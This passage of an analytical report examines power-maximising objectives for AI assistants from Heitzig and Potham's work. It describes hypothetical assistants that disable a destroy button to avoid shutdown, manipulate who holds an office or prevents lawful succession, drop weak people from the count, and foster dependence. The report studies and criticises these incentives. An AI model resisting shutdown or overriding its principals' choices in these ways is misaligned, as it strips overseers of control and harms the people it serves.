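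Each added option gives the person another possible goal but makes all the others harder to attain. Heitzig and Potham show that goal-attainment power is highest at about

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2, a person with e^β = 9 does best with eight options and a person with e^β = 3 does best with two. The second person succeeds three times in four when there are two options, just like the person who slips at the fork. The next table is again a worked example, in bits:

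| Measure | Person | 2 options | 8 options | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, recording the option they pressed | Either | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Capacity, recording the option they intended | e^β = 9 | 0.53 | 0.78 | +0.25 |
| Capacity, recording the option they intended | e^β = 3 | 0.19 | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| Goal-attainment power | e^β = 9 | 0.70 | 1.34 | +0.64 |
| Goal-attainment power | e^β = 3 | 0.17 | −0.47 | −0.64 |

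An assistant that records which option people pressed would give everyone the longer menu. An assistant that uses goal-attainment power would spare the less skilled person that menu, because they get what they want from it only 30% of the time, but would have reason to give it to the more skilled person. If it had six extra options to hand out and simply compared gains in bits, it would give all six to the person who already had more power. An assistant that uses channel capacity would also spare the less skilled options they can't use and direct usable ones to the skilled, though less strongly, once human error is part of the channel.

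Even a skilled person often chooses wrongly from the "best" menu. With eight options, they get what they want only 56% of the time. For highly skilled people, the formula rates larger menus higher until their success rate is close to (ζ − 1)/ζ, which is one half when ζ is 2 and about two thirds when ζ is 3. Few people would call a menu ideal if they chose wrongly from it half the time and could not undo the mistake. Heitzig and Potham conclude that their robot would not overwhelm people with options, but how far that is true depends on ζ, which they chose largely for its symmetry.

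The model also treats a menu as a flat list. Suppose the assistant replaces the eight options with three questions in a row, each with two answers, and the less skilled person answers each question as reliably as they choose at the fork. They get the outcome they want 42% of the time instead of 30%, and their score rises from −0.47 to 0.51 bits, which is better than with the two-option menu. They also keep all eight outcomes. An assistant that estimates people's skill from flat menus may therefore withhold options that people could use with a better layout.

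### Help with mistakes

An assistant can empower someone by adding options, but also by teaching, catching errors, or explaining what it will do. These other kinds of help raise a person's power score only if the score accounts for their mistakes.

Heitzig and Potham analyze a robot that asks for confirmation. A person wants one of two things done and gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability each time. The robot acts if every confirmation matches the original order; otherwise, the person starts again. Asking more often catches more errors but takes longer, and people sometimes fail to confirm a correct order. With a 10% error rate and a discount factor of 0.99, the best robot asks once before acting. A robot that maximizes channel capacity has no reason to ask, because its calculation assumes the person makes no mistakes.

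In a worked example of the same formula with ζ = 2, the best number of confirmations raises the power of the person with a 10% error rate from 0.67 to 0.89 bits. For a person who errs 25% of the time, the best number is two, which raises their power from 0.14 to 0.70 bits, more than twice the gain. An assistant that counts skill would therefore give extra options to the more skilled person and extra checking to the less skilled one. Which of them it favors overall depends on the kind of help it can offer.

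People also make mistakes because they don't know what the assistant will do. In their earlier version, Heitzig and Potham model a person who expects the robot to do the worst its commitments allow. They say they chose this assumption, which isn't meant to be realistic, because it gives the robot a reason to label its buttons properly and to promise how it will respond to certain commands. The later version reaches a similar result with less extreme assumptions. If a perfectly rational person is unsure how the robot will act, the robot does at least as well by openly committing to its best plan as by keeping the plan to itself.

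Teaching raises skill directly. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the situation, which rewards a robot for bringing people into situations where they choose better. They expect such a robot to teach useful skills, though they call this an intuition and have not proved it. The menu formula gives an estimate of the reward. With eight options, a lesson that raises a person's e^β from 3 to 9 adds 1.81 bits, and one that raises it from 9 to 27 adds about 1 bit. If both lessons take the same time, the assistant teaches the less skilled person first. If the less skilled person needs twice as many hours to improve that much, it teaches the more skilled person first. Under a capacity score that records the options people press, neither lesson has any value.

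C(g) is the chance that a person reaches a goal with the robot present, so the robot can raise it either by teaching the person or by doing the work itself. Someone who depends completely on the robot can therefore have a high score. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot should plan as if it had a small probability of breaking down at any step, which would make the skills people keep without it worth more.

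### The case for leaving skill out, and the case against

The main objection to leaving skill out is that people get credit for control they can't use. The blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without telling them what the buttons do. If the remote has eight buttons, its channel capacity is 3 bits whether or not the buttons are labeled. A person who has to guess has a one-in-eight chance of reaching whichever of the eight outcomes they want, which gives a goal-attainment power of −3 bits. Correct labels would raise it to 3 bits.

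Passwords cause the same problem. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, an agent could control an online shop only after finding a username and password on a hidden page and typing them in. GPT-4o with a memory of the previous step logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, while the same model without memory and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed to log in. Over a long enough series of actions, all three have the same channel capacity, because any of them could type the right password. A capacity score would therefore treat everyone as having access to every account.

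Leaving skill out has advantages, though. The assistant doesn't need to judge anyone's skill, so it can't give a person less because it thinks they lack it. Leaving skill out also keeps options open for people who may learn to use them later. A beginner at the piano gets little out of most of the keys, but removing the ones they play badly wouldn't help them. A measure that counts skill handles this case well only if the assistant looks far enough ahead and expects the beginner to improve.

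Once skill counts, the help a person gets depends on the assistant's estimate of their competence. If the assistant confuses the two people in the menu example, it gives two options to the one who could handle eight and eight to the one who can handle two, and each loses 0.64 bits. A designer could avoid judging individuals by assuming the same skill for everyone. If the assistant assumes an e^β of 5, both people in the example get four options, and each loses about 0.17 bits compared with their own best menu. Assuming equal skill also still avoids the absurdity of the unlabeled remote.

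Good individual estimates are hard to get because an assistant that doesn't know what people want can't easily tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. If someone who normally takes the stairs presses the elevator button, they may have made a mistake or they may be tired. Heitzig and Potham suggest estimating β from observations, and they cite a study that classified people's mental workload from electrical recordings of their brains. Workload is at best an indirect sign of whether someone will press the button they want. People with unusual goals are especially likely to be misjudged, since choices that make sense for a goal missing from the list will look like errors.

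The estimate can also be wrong in the assistant's favor. Every capability in the formula comes from the assistant's model of human behavior, so if that model overestimates what people can do, the assistant gets a high score without making anyone better off. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could lead to such "convenient" but inaccurate models, particularly of how humans behave, and call for independent testers to look for these failures.

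## Combining several people's power into one score

An assistant that serves several people needs a way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. A designer can provide one by combining everyone's power into an aggregate, a single score for the assistant to maximize. The simplest aggregate is the sum of everyone's power in bits, which *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* uses in an experiment with one user and one bystander. Whether the sum favors capable people depends on how each person's power grows with help. The numerical examples below are calculated from the formulas unless a source is given.

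### What a plain sum rewards

Suppose an assistant divides eight options between two people, each of whom can reliably bring about any option they receive. With four options each, they each have 2 bits of empowerment, and the sum is 4 bits. If one person gets seven options and the other gets one, the sum is log₂ 7 + log₂ 1, or about 2.8 bits. The assistant therefore divides the options equally. Adding logarithms ranks divisions the same way as multiplying the numbers of options, and 4 × 4 is more than 7 × 1.

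The sum gives no weight to equality itself, though. If two people have four options each, the total is 4 bits. It is still 4 bits if one has eight options and the other has two, because the first person's gain of four makes up for the other's loss of two.

Maximizing the sum divides help much less equally when help multiplies what people can already do. Suppose Carla and Dan both start at zero bits and share six hours of an assistant's time. Each hour gives Carla control over one more independent yes-or-no matter, which doubles the combinations she can choose from and adds 1 bit. Dan needs two hours for the same gain, so he gains 0.5 bits per hour. Each hour adds more to the sum if it goes to Carla, so she gets all six, and she would even if Dan gained 0.99 bits per hour. She ends with 6 bits and Dan with none, while three hours each would have given a sum of 4.5.

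Heitzig and Potham consider a constant rate of this kind plausible for money that people use to pay others to make independent choices in their favor.

### Sen's objection, applied to bits

The economist Amartya Sen raised a similar objection to utilitarianism, which judges a situation by the sum of everyone's utility. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) gives the example of a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Dividing a fixed income to maximize total utility gives the pleasure-wizard more of it. The disabled person is then worse off both because they have less income and because they get less utility from the same income. The objection concerns people who have less and also gain less from help, or in this report's terms, people who are both less capable and less empowerable. Sen did not claim that disadvantaged people always gain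 less from extra income.

Sen proposed comparing people by their capabilities, meaning what they can actually do and be, because people differ greatly in how well they turn goods into capabilities. *The Capability Approach* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) illustrates this with a bicycle, which gives a lot of mobility to someone who learned to ride as a child and very little to someone who never learned or has a physical impairment. Its usefulness also depends on whether the roads are decent and the society lets women cycle.

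Goal-attainment power measures what people can do, as Sen proposed. But Sen also pointed out that someone could add up an index of capabilities just as utilitarians add up utility. An assistant that maximizes total capability instead of total utility still has reason to give more resources to the person who makes better use of them.

The strength of this effect depends on the form a disadvantage takes. Suppose the number of places a person can visit is proportional to their travel budget, and a disabled traveler can visit half as many as another traveler with the same money. Doubling either budget adds one bit, so maximizing the sum of bits divides the money equally. Because of the logarithm, a disadvantage that halves someone's *options* doesn't affect how the money is divided, but one that halves the *bits* they gain does, as with Dan. The equal division still doesn't compensate the disabled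 traveler, who can visit only half as many places.

### Giving more weight to people with less power

Heitzig and Potham did not want their robot to concentrate power in the hands of a few. They combine individual scores with this formula:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

I is one person's power in bits, the sum is over everyone the designer includes, and ξ is a positive number that sets how much inequality matters. When ξ is 1, 2^(−I) is one divided by the person's number of reliable options. For two people with four options each, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and P is 1 bit. If one person has seven options and the other has one, the sum is 1/7 + 1, and P is about −0.19. If they have eight and two, P is about 0.68, although this division ties with four each under the plain sum.

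In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms, as they do for individual power. In plain words, the main ones are:

- *Anonymity:* The score depends on how much power people have, but not on who has it.
- *Independence:* A person who has equal power in two situations has no bearing on which situation ranks higher.
- *Disempowerment focus:* Adding an all-powerful person changes nothing.
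- *Delay invariance:* Making all goals less attainable by the same factor does not change the ranking of situations.
- *Inequality aversion:* Moving some bits from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the score, provided it doesn't reverse their order.
- *Limited trade-off:* Some losses to one person are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them.

Anonymity, independence, and the requirement that the score rise smoothly with each person's power I imply that the ranking depends on a sum with one term per person. Delay invariance requires the ranking to stay the same when every goal becomes less attainable by the same factor, which subtracts the same number of bits from everyone's power. Only three kinds of term meet this requirement: 2^(ξI), I itself, and −2^(−ξI).

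Adding up 2^(ξI) with ξ = 1 gives the total number of options, so seven options for one person and one for another score the same as four each. Adding up I gives the total number of bits, which doesn't change when a bit moves from one person to another. Inequality aversion rules out both terms, and so does limited trade-off, because both can grow without limit. That leaves −2^(−ξI). The outer logarithm converts the result to bits without changing the ranking.

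Disempowerment focus would rule out the plain sum even without either of the last two axioms, because adding an all-powerful person would make the sum infinite. A designer who accepts it along with the more general axioms must therefore also accept inequality aversion. Disempowerment focus also means that including anyone whose power is limited lowers P, so P can only sensibly compare situations that include the same people.

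### Dividing the six hours again

Under this formula, a small gain to someone who already has I bits of power is weighted in proportion to 2^(−ξI), so each extra bit they have divides that weight by 2^ξ. With ξ = 1, the assistant gives an hour of help to someone who is 3 bits ahead of another person only if they would gain more than eight times as much from it.

The assistant keeps giving time to Carla until her faster rate no longer makes up for the lower weight of her gains. If she gets x hours, this happens when

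2^(−ξx) = 0.5 · 2^(−0.5ξ(6 − x))

The solution is x = 2 + 2/(3ξ), as long as this is no more than 6. It gives the following divisions:

| Aggregate | Carla's hours | Dan's hours | Carla's bits | Dan's bits | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| P with ξ = 0.5 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 4.67 |
| P with ξ = 1 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 4.33 |
| P with ξ = 3 | 2.22 | 3.78 | 2.22 | 1.89 | 4.11 |
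| P as ξ grows without limit | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With ξ = 1, Dan gets more of the assistant's time than Carla but still ends up with less power. Carla finishes 1/ξ bits ahead because she gains power twice as fast as Dan. If she gained it four times as fast, she would finish 2/ξ bits ahead. A higher ξ therefore reduces the advantage of being easy to empower but never removes it entirely.

When ξ is one sixth or less, Carla gets all six hours and Dan gets none, just as under the plain sum. The axioms only require ξ to be positive, so an assistant can use an aggregate that satisfies the inequality axiom and still give all the hours to the faster converter. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in their 2025 version but left the value open in 2026.

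### When equal division is best

Heitzig and Potham also consider two people who would each get f(m) bits of power from m units of a resource. They conclude that the robot will generally divide the resource equally unless f is too convex, meaning that each further unit adds much more power than the one before.

If M units are available, maximizing P means choosing m to minimize

2^(−ξf(m)) + 2^(−ξf(M − m))

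Call the first term g(m), so that the second is g(M − m). If g is convex over the whole range from 0 to M, its average at two unequal amounts is never less than its value at the midpoint, so equal division is best. Differentiating g twice gives

g″ = ξ ln 2 · g · [ξ ln 2 · (f′)² − f″]

Since g is positive, it is convex wherever

f″ ≤ ξ ln 2 · (f′)²

Here f′ is the power an extra unit adds, and f″ is how quickly that amount grows. The corresponding condition for the plain sum is f″ ≤ 0, which rules out increasing returns. The formula for P allows some increasing returns, and allows more as ξ rises.

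The supplement to Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version gives f(m) = m² as an example where the condition fails. Half a unit is worth a quarter of a bit, and a whole unit is worth a full bit. With one unit to divide between two people and ξ = 1, the robot gives all of it to one person. Adding a small logarithmic term to the function makes having none of the resource extremely bad, so the robot gives about 14% to one person and the rest to the other.

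Concentrating a resource is not always unfair. Two people can't use half a ladder each, but one of them can climb if given the whole ladder. The robot's choice also depends on how much there is to divide. With f(m) = m² and two units, it gives one to each person, because a single unit is enough to be useful. With only one unit, the robot would also divide it equally if ξ were raised to 4.

Heitzig and Potham also tested equal division in a more detailed model. The world has many yes-or-no features, each controlled by an agent who flips a coin unless someone pays for a particular choice. Each possible goal requires some number of features to be a certain way, and a person can pay for as many of these as they can afford and leave the rest to chance. Power in this model is neither convex nor concave in money, but equal division is still best when the total is an even number of units. This holds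 under several ways of weighting specific and unspecific goals. The result applies only to people who are equally good at using money, which Carla and Dan are not.

### People who cannot use the help

The formula compensates for a moderate disadvantage, but it compensates less for a severe one. The next table again shows how six hours are divided when ξ = 1. Carla still gains 1 bit per hour, while Dan's rate varies.

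| Dan's bits per hour | Dan's hours | Dan's bits | Carla's bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.25 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 2.80 |
| 0.1 | 2.43 | 0.24 | 3.57 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

At first the assistant gives Dan extra time to make up for his slower progress. As his rate falls further, the help does him so little good that the assistant gives more of it to Carla. When his rate is below one sixty-fourth of a bit per hour, the assistant gives him no time.

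A higher ξ would lower that threshold, but no value of ξ helps Dan if his rate is exactly zero. His term in the sum is then fixed, so the only way to raise P is to help Carla, however powerful she already is. The longer menus in the two-person skill example lower the less skilled person's goal-attainment power, so an assistant maximizing P would also give them to the more skilled person.

The formula also does not penalize a widening gap in itself. Suppose one person has 10 bits and another has 1. If the first rises to 20 bits and the second stays at 1, P increases by about 0.003 with ξ = 1. A robot that strictly maximized P would therefore always help the first person rather than waste the help. Heitzig and Potham intend their robot to maximize softly, meaning that it prefers better actions without always choosing the best. At the setting they used in their gridworld experiment, a difference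 of 0.003 bits in a one-time choice would make helping the first person only about 1% more likely than wasting the help.

Such help would be harmless if the second person's power really stayed the same. But people with much more power can often use it against others, and the assistant would have to predict this to take it into account. Heitzig and Potham expect inequality aversion to make their robot reluctant to give people the means to harm others. They did not study how one person's power affects another's and name this as a question for future research.

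Someone in Dan's position may need a different kind of help. A person who cannot ride a bicycle might still benefit from lessons, a tricycle or a bus route. The formula would score any of these highly if the assistant could provide them, because it gives a lot of weight to gains for people with little power. Inequality aversion therefore protects people who are hard to empower only to the extent that the assistant can provide something they can use.

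### Could there be a power monster?

Someone who turns resources into power very efficiently resembles the "utility monster" that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* defines it as a being that converts resources into wellbeing more efficiently than ordinary people, without limit. Maximizing total utility would seem to require everyone else to sacrifice themselves for it.

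Heitzig and Potham reply that their measure avoids domination by such a being, because a person's capability to attain a goal always lies between 0 and 1. This answers the version of the objection in which someone claims that attaining a single goal is worth a million times more to them than to anyone else.

But individual power adds up capabilities over a person's possible goals, and the formula doesn't limit the number of goals. A person who controls 20 independent switches can attain any of about a million combinations, which gives 20 bits of power if each combination is a goal. Each further switch adds a bit. A fixed list of N goals would limit each person's power to log₂ N bits, but that limit may be too high to matter. Carla gets all six hours under the plain sum even though no single capability exceeds 1.

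The protection against a utility monster comes from the aggregate, P, rather than from the limit on each capability. However powerful Carla becomes, her term 2^(−ξI) cannot fall below zero. With ξ = 1, once she has 3 bits, further power can reduce the sum by at most 1/8, while Dan's first bit would reduce it by 1/2. A designer who instead took a plain sum of goal-attainment power would still face the utility monster objection.

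How a designer lists goals also affects the comparison between people. Suppose two people are equally capable, but the list divides each of one person's goals into four equally attainable variants. That person appears to have 2 extra bits of power, so with ξ = 1 their gains count only a quarter as much as the other person's. The plain sum would not be affected in this example, because the same improvement would still give both people the same number of bits. Inequality aversion weights people's gains according to how much power they already have, so errors in measuring that power distort the weights.

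Chappell questions how strong the original objection is by imagining a monster that starts out in massive suffering. Many people may then change their minds and think it right to help the monster. The same applies to power. If the fast converter starts with nothing and the slow one has 10 bits, maximizing either the plain sum or P means helping the fast converter first, and few people would object. It seems reasonable for the assistant to consider efficiency, as long as it also considers how much power each person already has.

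### Protecting a person's last bit

A higher ξ protects people with little power more strongly. Suppose one person falls from 1 bit of power to zero, losing their last choice between two outcomes. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k other people who start at 1 bit each can make up for that loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1.

With ξ = 3, this covers seven other people. Each person with 1 bit contributes 2^(−3) = 1/8 to the sum, so all eight contribute 1 in total. If one person falls to zero bits, that person alone contributes 1. The other seven contributions can shrink but always stay above zero, so the sum is above 1 and P is lower than before, even if each of the seven gains control over a million outcomes.

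With eight other people, the sum starts at 9/8, and the assistant can now lower it by taking away one person's last bit if the other eight each go from two options to five.

The value of ξ therefore sets how many people's gains one person's last bit of power can outweigh. That number is 1 when ξ = 1 and 1,023 when ξ = 10. When ξ = 33, one person's last bit would outweigh any gains to everyone else alive, if they all started at 1 bit.

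### Objections to strong inequality aversion

As ξ grows, P comes to depend almost entirely on the person with the least power. Economists call the strict version of this priority leximin. It compares the worst-off people in two situations, and if they are equally well off, it compares the next worst-off, and so on. Sen criticized leximin for ignoring how much people gain or lose. It ranks levels of 3 and 2 above levels of 4 and 1, and also above levels of 10 and 1. If we treat these levels as bits, P gives the same rankings even with ξ = 1, and it would still rank 3 and 2 higher no matter how far the 10 was raised.

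This can greatly reduce what the faster converter gains. Suppose Dan gains only 0.01 bits per hour and ξ is 100. He gets about 5.87 of the six hours and ends with 0.06 bits. Carla ends with 0.13 bits, though she could have had 6. The slow converter gets almost all the help and gains almost nothing from it, which is close to the opposite of the utility monster. If Dan's rate fell from 0.01 to exactly zero, all six hours would go to Carla, so a small difference in the assistant's estimate of what Dan can do would decide who gets nearly everything.

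Sen also objected that leximin ignores how many people lose out for the sake of the worst-off. Limiting the priority to conflicts between two people doesn't easily fix this. Sen cites a proof that, under standard conditions, a rule that always favors a worse-off person over one better-off person must also favor them over any number of better-off people. The formula for P avoids this result because it favors the better-off person when the worse-off person's gain is small enough. The number of people affected therefore still matters, although with a high ξ even a very large group's gains may not outweigh those of one worse-off person.

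The protection applies whether or not the choice matters to the person. Someone's last bit might be a choice between two colors for a wall, unless the designer leaves trivial goals off the list. With ξ = 3, that bit would still outweigh any gains to seven people who start with one bit each.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some of their axioms may seem extreme, particularly in how much inequality aversion they require. They defend these axioms by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea from social choice theory that each person keeps certain choices that benefits to others cannot override. This is an attractive reason to protect a person's last bit of power, because a right not to lose all control is easier to defend than a general preference for equality. It also fits their concern with disempowerment.

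However, the formula treats the last bit like any other. Suppose eight people have 10 bits each, which is 1,024 options, and one of them drops to 9 bits, or 512 options. With ξ = 3, no gain to the other seven can make up for this loss either. The arithmetic is the same as before because delay invariance requires the ranking to stay the same when everyone gains or loses the same number of bits. A minimal right would normally guarantee a basic level of control, and someone with 512 options is presumably well above that level.

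The protection also disappears when someone else has even less. If one person has 1 bit and another has none, the assistant can raise P by taking the first person's last bit and giving the second person 2 bits. That may sometimes be right, but it is not how people usually understand rights. A designer who wants a guaranteed minimum for everyone would have to add it as a separate rule.

### Whether the same person always has less

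The formula for P combines people's power at one moment, and Heitzig and Potham then combine these scores over time. As a result, the objective has the same value whether people take turns being powerless or one person is always powerless. Suppose that at each of two moments one person has 2 bits and the other has none. P is the same at both moments whether or not they swap places in between.

Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first combines each person's power over their lifetime and then combines the results across people. With ξ = 2, a corresponding parameter of 1 for inequality over time, and no discounting, the score is about −1.6 if the two people take turns having less power and about −2.1 if the same person always has less, so an assistant maximizing this score would prefer taking turns. With both parameters at 1, the two cases score the same.

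The choice to combine people first was mostly practical. It gives a measure of humanity's power at each moment, which can serve as a reward for training, and it is the more common order in the economics of growth and climate. But if the worry is that control will steadily move toward the same people, there is a good case for first combining each person's power over their lifetime, with ξ set higher than the parameter for time.

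## Defining whose power counts: a named person, a role or everyone

Whether an assistant maximizes one user's power or an aggregate of several people's, it needs a rule for whose power counts. The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes a single human, but a designer could easily aim it at one chosen person, as the paper points out. The paper urges care with this choice because power has historically been unequal. It adds that changing one sign would produce an assistant that minimizes someone's power, which people could use against their political opponents.

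The paper does not discuss what happens when a new person takes the user's place. In its formula, "the human" is effectively a position held by whoever uses the human's controls, because the program records any actions that come through them. A designer who wants the objective to stay with the original person has to add that requirement.

The following example, whose scores are calculated from simple assumptions and not taken from published results, shows why this matters. Alice directs a public agency that has an AI assistant. The assistant's score is the sum of the power it counts at each step, in bits, with each step given 0.9 times the weight of the one before. Alice has 2 bits of power while she is director, so if she stays permanently, the score is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20. Whenever a new director takes over, the post is empty for one step and the director's power counts as zero.

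### Whoever holds the role

A *role-following objective* counts the power of whoever is the principal, the person the assistant is meant to serve, at each moment. Suppose Bob would have 4 bits as director. If the assistant gets him appointed immediately, it loses one step and then earns 4 bits per step, for a score of 0.9 × 40 = 36. Keeping Alice would score only 20, so the assistant has a strong reason to replace her.

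Installing Bob could raise the score even if he were less than twice as powerful as the current director. A new director with x bits gives a score of 9x, which is more than 20 whenever x is above about 2.2. Once Bob is director, the assistant would gain by replacing him with anyone who would have more than about 4.4 bits. The empty step is only a weak deterrent. Even if the post stayed empty for six steps, installing Bob would score 21.3.

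The score is the same whether Alice retires, loses a vote or dies, and whether or not anyone approved of Bob. A designer may have chosen this objective so that the assistant would accept a properly appointed new director, but the formula also gives the assistant a reason to bring about a change of director.

Scoring capacity by the buttons people press gives two directors with identical controls the same score. This removes one reason to replace Alice with Bob, but Bob could still score higher because he has more money or allies.

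Giving less weight to the future also helps. If each step had less than half the weight of the one before, installing Bob would no longer be worth the empty step. But an assistant that shortsighted would also take few actions that benefit Alice only later.

### One named person

A *person-fixed objective* counts Alice's power whether or not she is director. Under this objective, installing Bob becomes a bad plan. If Alice keeps 0.5 bits of power as a private citizen, installing him lowers the score from 20 to 5.

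The assistant now has an incentive to prevent lawful succession. Suppose Alice holds office for steps 0 through 4 and then leaves. Her time in office contributes 8.2 to the score and her life afterward contributes 2.95, about 11.1 in total. If she stayed in office indefinitely, the score would be 20. The assistant therefore gains if the agency postpones the appointment of a successor, changes the rules on term limits or finds fault with every candidate.

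The assistant would even accept less power for Alice now in exchange for a longer term. If an emergency arrangement kept her in office for good but left her with only 1.2 bits, it would score 12, so the assistant would prefer it to a normal term at 2 bits. Alice's wishes don't affect the score, so her retirement counts as a loss even if she is looking forward to it.

A person-fixed objective makes more sense for a private assistant. Nobody should be able to take over Alice's personal assistant just because they would have more power with it. The same rule causes problems for an office that is supposed to pass from one person to another, because an assistant that an agency paid for would keep serving the agency's former director.

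### Gain over what the holder could do without help

The role-following objective gives the assistant credit for power Bob would have anyway. A designer might try to fix this by counting only the gain over a *reference policy*, the behavior used for comparison, which here is doing nothing. Suppose Alice would have 1 bit as director without help and 2 with it, while Bob would have 3.5 without help and 4 with it. The assistant then adds 1 bit per step for Alice but only half a bit for Bob. Keeping Alice now scores 10, compared with 4.5 for installing Bob.

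But Carol would have no power as director without help and 3 bits with it, so installing her scores 27. The assistant now favors the candidate whose power it can increase most, instead of the most capable one. It would also replace Alice with Erin, who would go from zero to 1.5 bits, for a score of 13.5, even though the director would then have less power than before.

The table compares the three objectives. "Alice leaves at step 5" means that the post is empty for that step and Bob holds it from step 6.

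| Plan | Role-following | Person-fixed (Alice) | Gain over no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice stays for good | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Alice leaves at step 5, then Bob | 29.4 | 11.1 | 6.8 |
| Bob takes over now | 36 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Carol takes over now | 27 | 5 | 27 |

If Bob is Alice's lawful successor, none of these objectives gives the lawful plan the highest score. The role-following objective favors installing Bob early. The other two favor keeping Alice in place over letting Bob succeed her, and the one that counts gains also gives the assistant a reason to install Carol. Helping Bob adds little to that objective's score because he hardly needs the help.

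Counting gains also creates a reason to make people dependent. Suppose Alice gets so used to the assistant that she can no longer do anything without it. Her power without help falls from 1 bit to zero, so her measured gain doubles from 1 bit to 2, though her power with help is still 2 bits. A designer could prevent this by estimating each candidate's unaided power at the start and never revising it. Subtracting the same number for everyone would still leave the assistant favoring Bob. With 1 bit subtracted from every step, keeping Alice scores 10 and installing Bob scores 26, the same gap of 16 as before.

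### Counting everyone

Heitzig and Potham's aggregate P covers everyone on a list rather than a single principal, so Alice still counts if Bob becomes director. The examples that follow use their formula with ξ = 1. Each person adds 2^(−bits) to a sum, and a smaller sum gives a higher P.

An assistant that maximizes P still has a reason to prefer one director over another. Suppose Bob has 3 bits outside the post. With Alice as director, Alice has 2 bits, Bob has 3 and P is 1.42. With Bob as director, Alice has 0.5 bits, Bob has 4 and P is 0.38. The assistant therefore has a reason to keep Alice in office after her term ends. If Bob had only 0.5 bits outside the post, as Alice would, P would be 0.06 with Alice as director and 0.38 with Bob, so the assistant would have a reason to install him. Inequality aversion leads the assistant to favor the candidate who would otherwise have little power.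 Between two such candidates, it favors the one who would have more power as director.

The assistant can also change the score by changing who is on the list. Suppose three people have 3, 3 and 0 bits. The sum is 1/8 + 1/8 + 1, so P is −0.32. If the assistant raises the third person to 3 bits, P rises to 1.42. If it leaves that person out of the count, P rises to 2. No amount of help to that person could raise P further, because under Heitzig and Potham's axioms, adding an all-powerful person doesn't change P, so leaving someone out scores the same as making them all-powerful.

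A stronger aversion to inequality (a higher ξ) gives more protection to people with little power who are on the list, but it also increases the gain in P from leaving the weakest person out. Dropping the third person raises P by about 8 bits when ξ is 3, compared with 2.3 when ξ is 1.

Other ways of combining people's power have different membership problems. A designer could divide the sum by the number of people before taking the logarithm, so that a longer list is not automatically worse. The three people would then score 1.26, but leaving out the weakest would raise the score to 3. Under a plain sum of bits, leaving out someone with no power doesn't change the total, but adding anyone with power raises it, so an assistant could gain by getting as many powerful beings as possible onto the list.

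The designer's definition of the list determines whether an assistant can exploit this. If "everyone" means all registered users, closing a struggling user's account raises P. If it means everyone the assistant's world model recognizes as human, a model that overlooks some people produces a higher P than an accurate one. This can happen without anyone harming those people, so the error could be hard to notice.

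If "everyone" means all living people, any death raises P. When one of the two people with 3 bits dies and leaves the list, P rises from −0.32 to −0.17. With a fixed list of names, the dead person stays on the list with no power and P falls to −1.09, so the assistant has a reason to keep that person alive. It has no such reason for the person who already has zero bits, unless it expects to be able to help them later.

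Anyone using a fixed list must also decide how to count people who are not yet born. If they join the list at birth, each birth lowers P because nobody has unlimited power, and an assistant that maximizes P has a reason to discourage births. If they are on the list from the start with zero bits, each birth raises P as soon as the child can do anything, and the assistant has a reason to encourage births.

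Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics and identifying who counts as human are likely to cause problems "in very large contexts." In their 2025 version, they added that any other approach to alignment would have the same problem. Both remarks seem to understate the problem with this formula. The problem already arises in the example with three people, and few other objectives value excluding a being as much as giving it unlimited power.

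### A button that destroys the assistant

Even when only one person's power counts, counting it is different from respecting that person's authority. Heitzig and Potham analyze a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A working button gives the person an extra choice, which is worth 1 bit. But pressing it takes away the robot's help, temporarily for the pause button and permanently for the destroy button.

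The paper proves that the robot will disable the destroy button in most cases. It usually allows the pause button, unless it expects the person to use either button too often or believes its help is worth too much. In the paper's numerical example, the person has 100 bits of empowerment with the robot's help and 90 without. The robot then enables the pause button only if it expects to be paused less than about one eleventh of the time.

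That threshold is probably too high. The published calculation scores each step using a power of the number of bits, such as 1/100, whereas the robot's objective uses 2^(−bits). On the objective's scale, with ξ and the parameter for inequality over time both set to 1, losing 10 bits makes a step 1,024 times worse, while having the button makes it only twice as good. The robot would then enable the pause button only if it expected to be paused less than about one thousandth of the time. This recalculation supports Heitzig and Potham's general result, but with a much lower threshold.

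Alice's assistant adds only 1 bit to her power, so it would always leave the pause button working. By the same formula, with the discount of 0.9, it would leave the destroy button working only if it thought the chance of her pressing it was below about 1.9% per step, even if she never used the pause button.

Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether this behavior is undesirable, because the robot behaves this way only when that increases human power by their measure. They have a point, since people in a city that depended on an AI system might not want one official to be able to destroy it on a whim. But the robot decides by its own estimate of how useful it is, and people most need to be able to destroy it when that estimate is wrong.

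### Power over the assistant instead of power in general

A different proposal, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025), counts only the principal's power over the AI. It would train AI models whose single overriding aim is to empower "designated human principals" to guide, correct and control them. An AI is *corrigible* if it lets people change it or shut it down. Under this proposal, the AI does not resist shutdown, reports its own possible flaws and asks for advice before it does anything irreversible. Potham also worked on the analysis of the destroy button, in which the robot weighs being shut down against the other things the person could do with its help. By contrast, a shutdown command in this proposal immediately overrides any reason the AI has to preserve itself.

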